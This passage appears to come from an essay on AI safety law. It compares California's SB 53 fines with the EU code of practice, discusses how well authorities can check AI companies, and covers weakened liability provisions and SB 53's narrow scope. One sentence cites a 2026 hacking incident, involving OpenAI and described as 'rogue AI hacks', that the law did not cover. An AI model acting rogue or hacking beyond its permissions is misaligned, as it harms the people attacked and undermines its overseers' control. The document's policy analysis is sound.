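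California's maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the state's main duties cover. The fine is negligible for the largest developers, and the publicity would probably hurt them more. The European fine increases with the size of the company. The code also lists risks that signatories can't leave out, which reduces their incentive to promise little.

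#### Who is responsible under these laws

The new laws leave the company responsible for preventing harm but make a public authority responsible for checking. This division is legitimate as long as the authority can do its part. If it can't, the company can treat the absence of objections from the authority as another reason to think it did enough.

It is not yet clear that the authorities can check how AI companies govern themselves. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Few people understand these models, and they change employers. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

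SB 53 does less for people who are harmed than it might have. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry and dropped provisions on safety and liability. Liability would have made developers bear more of the cost of a failure. A developer that publishes a framework, follows it and reports on time complies with SB 53 even if the framework was inadequate.

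SB 53 is also limited to extreme events, since it defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't cover sexual deepfakes of private individuals, the best-documented misuse of AI image generators. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, it also didn't cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed a broader bill, called the narrower scope a mistake.

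Incident reports could matter more in the long run than the fines. There is no equivalent for AI misuse of the compulsory emissions reports that King and Lenox relied on. If states widened their definition of an incident and collected reports from all developers in the same form, researchers could test whether companies with strict frameworks have fewer incidents than companies with loose ones.
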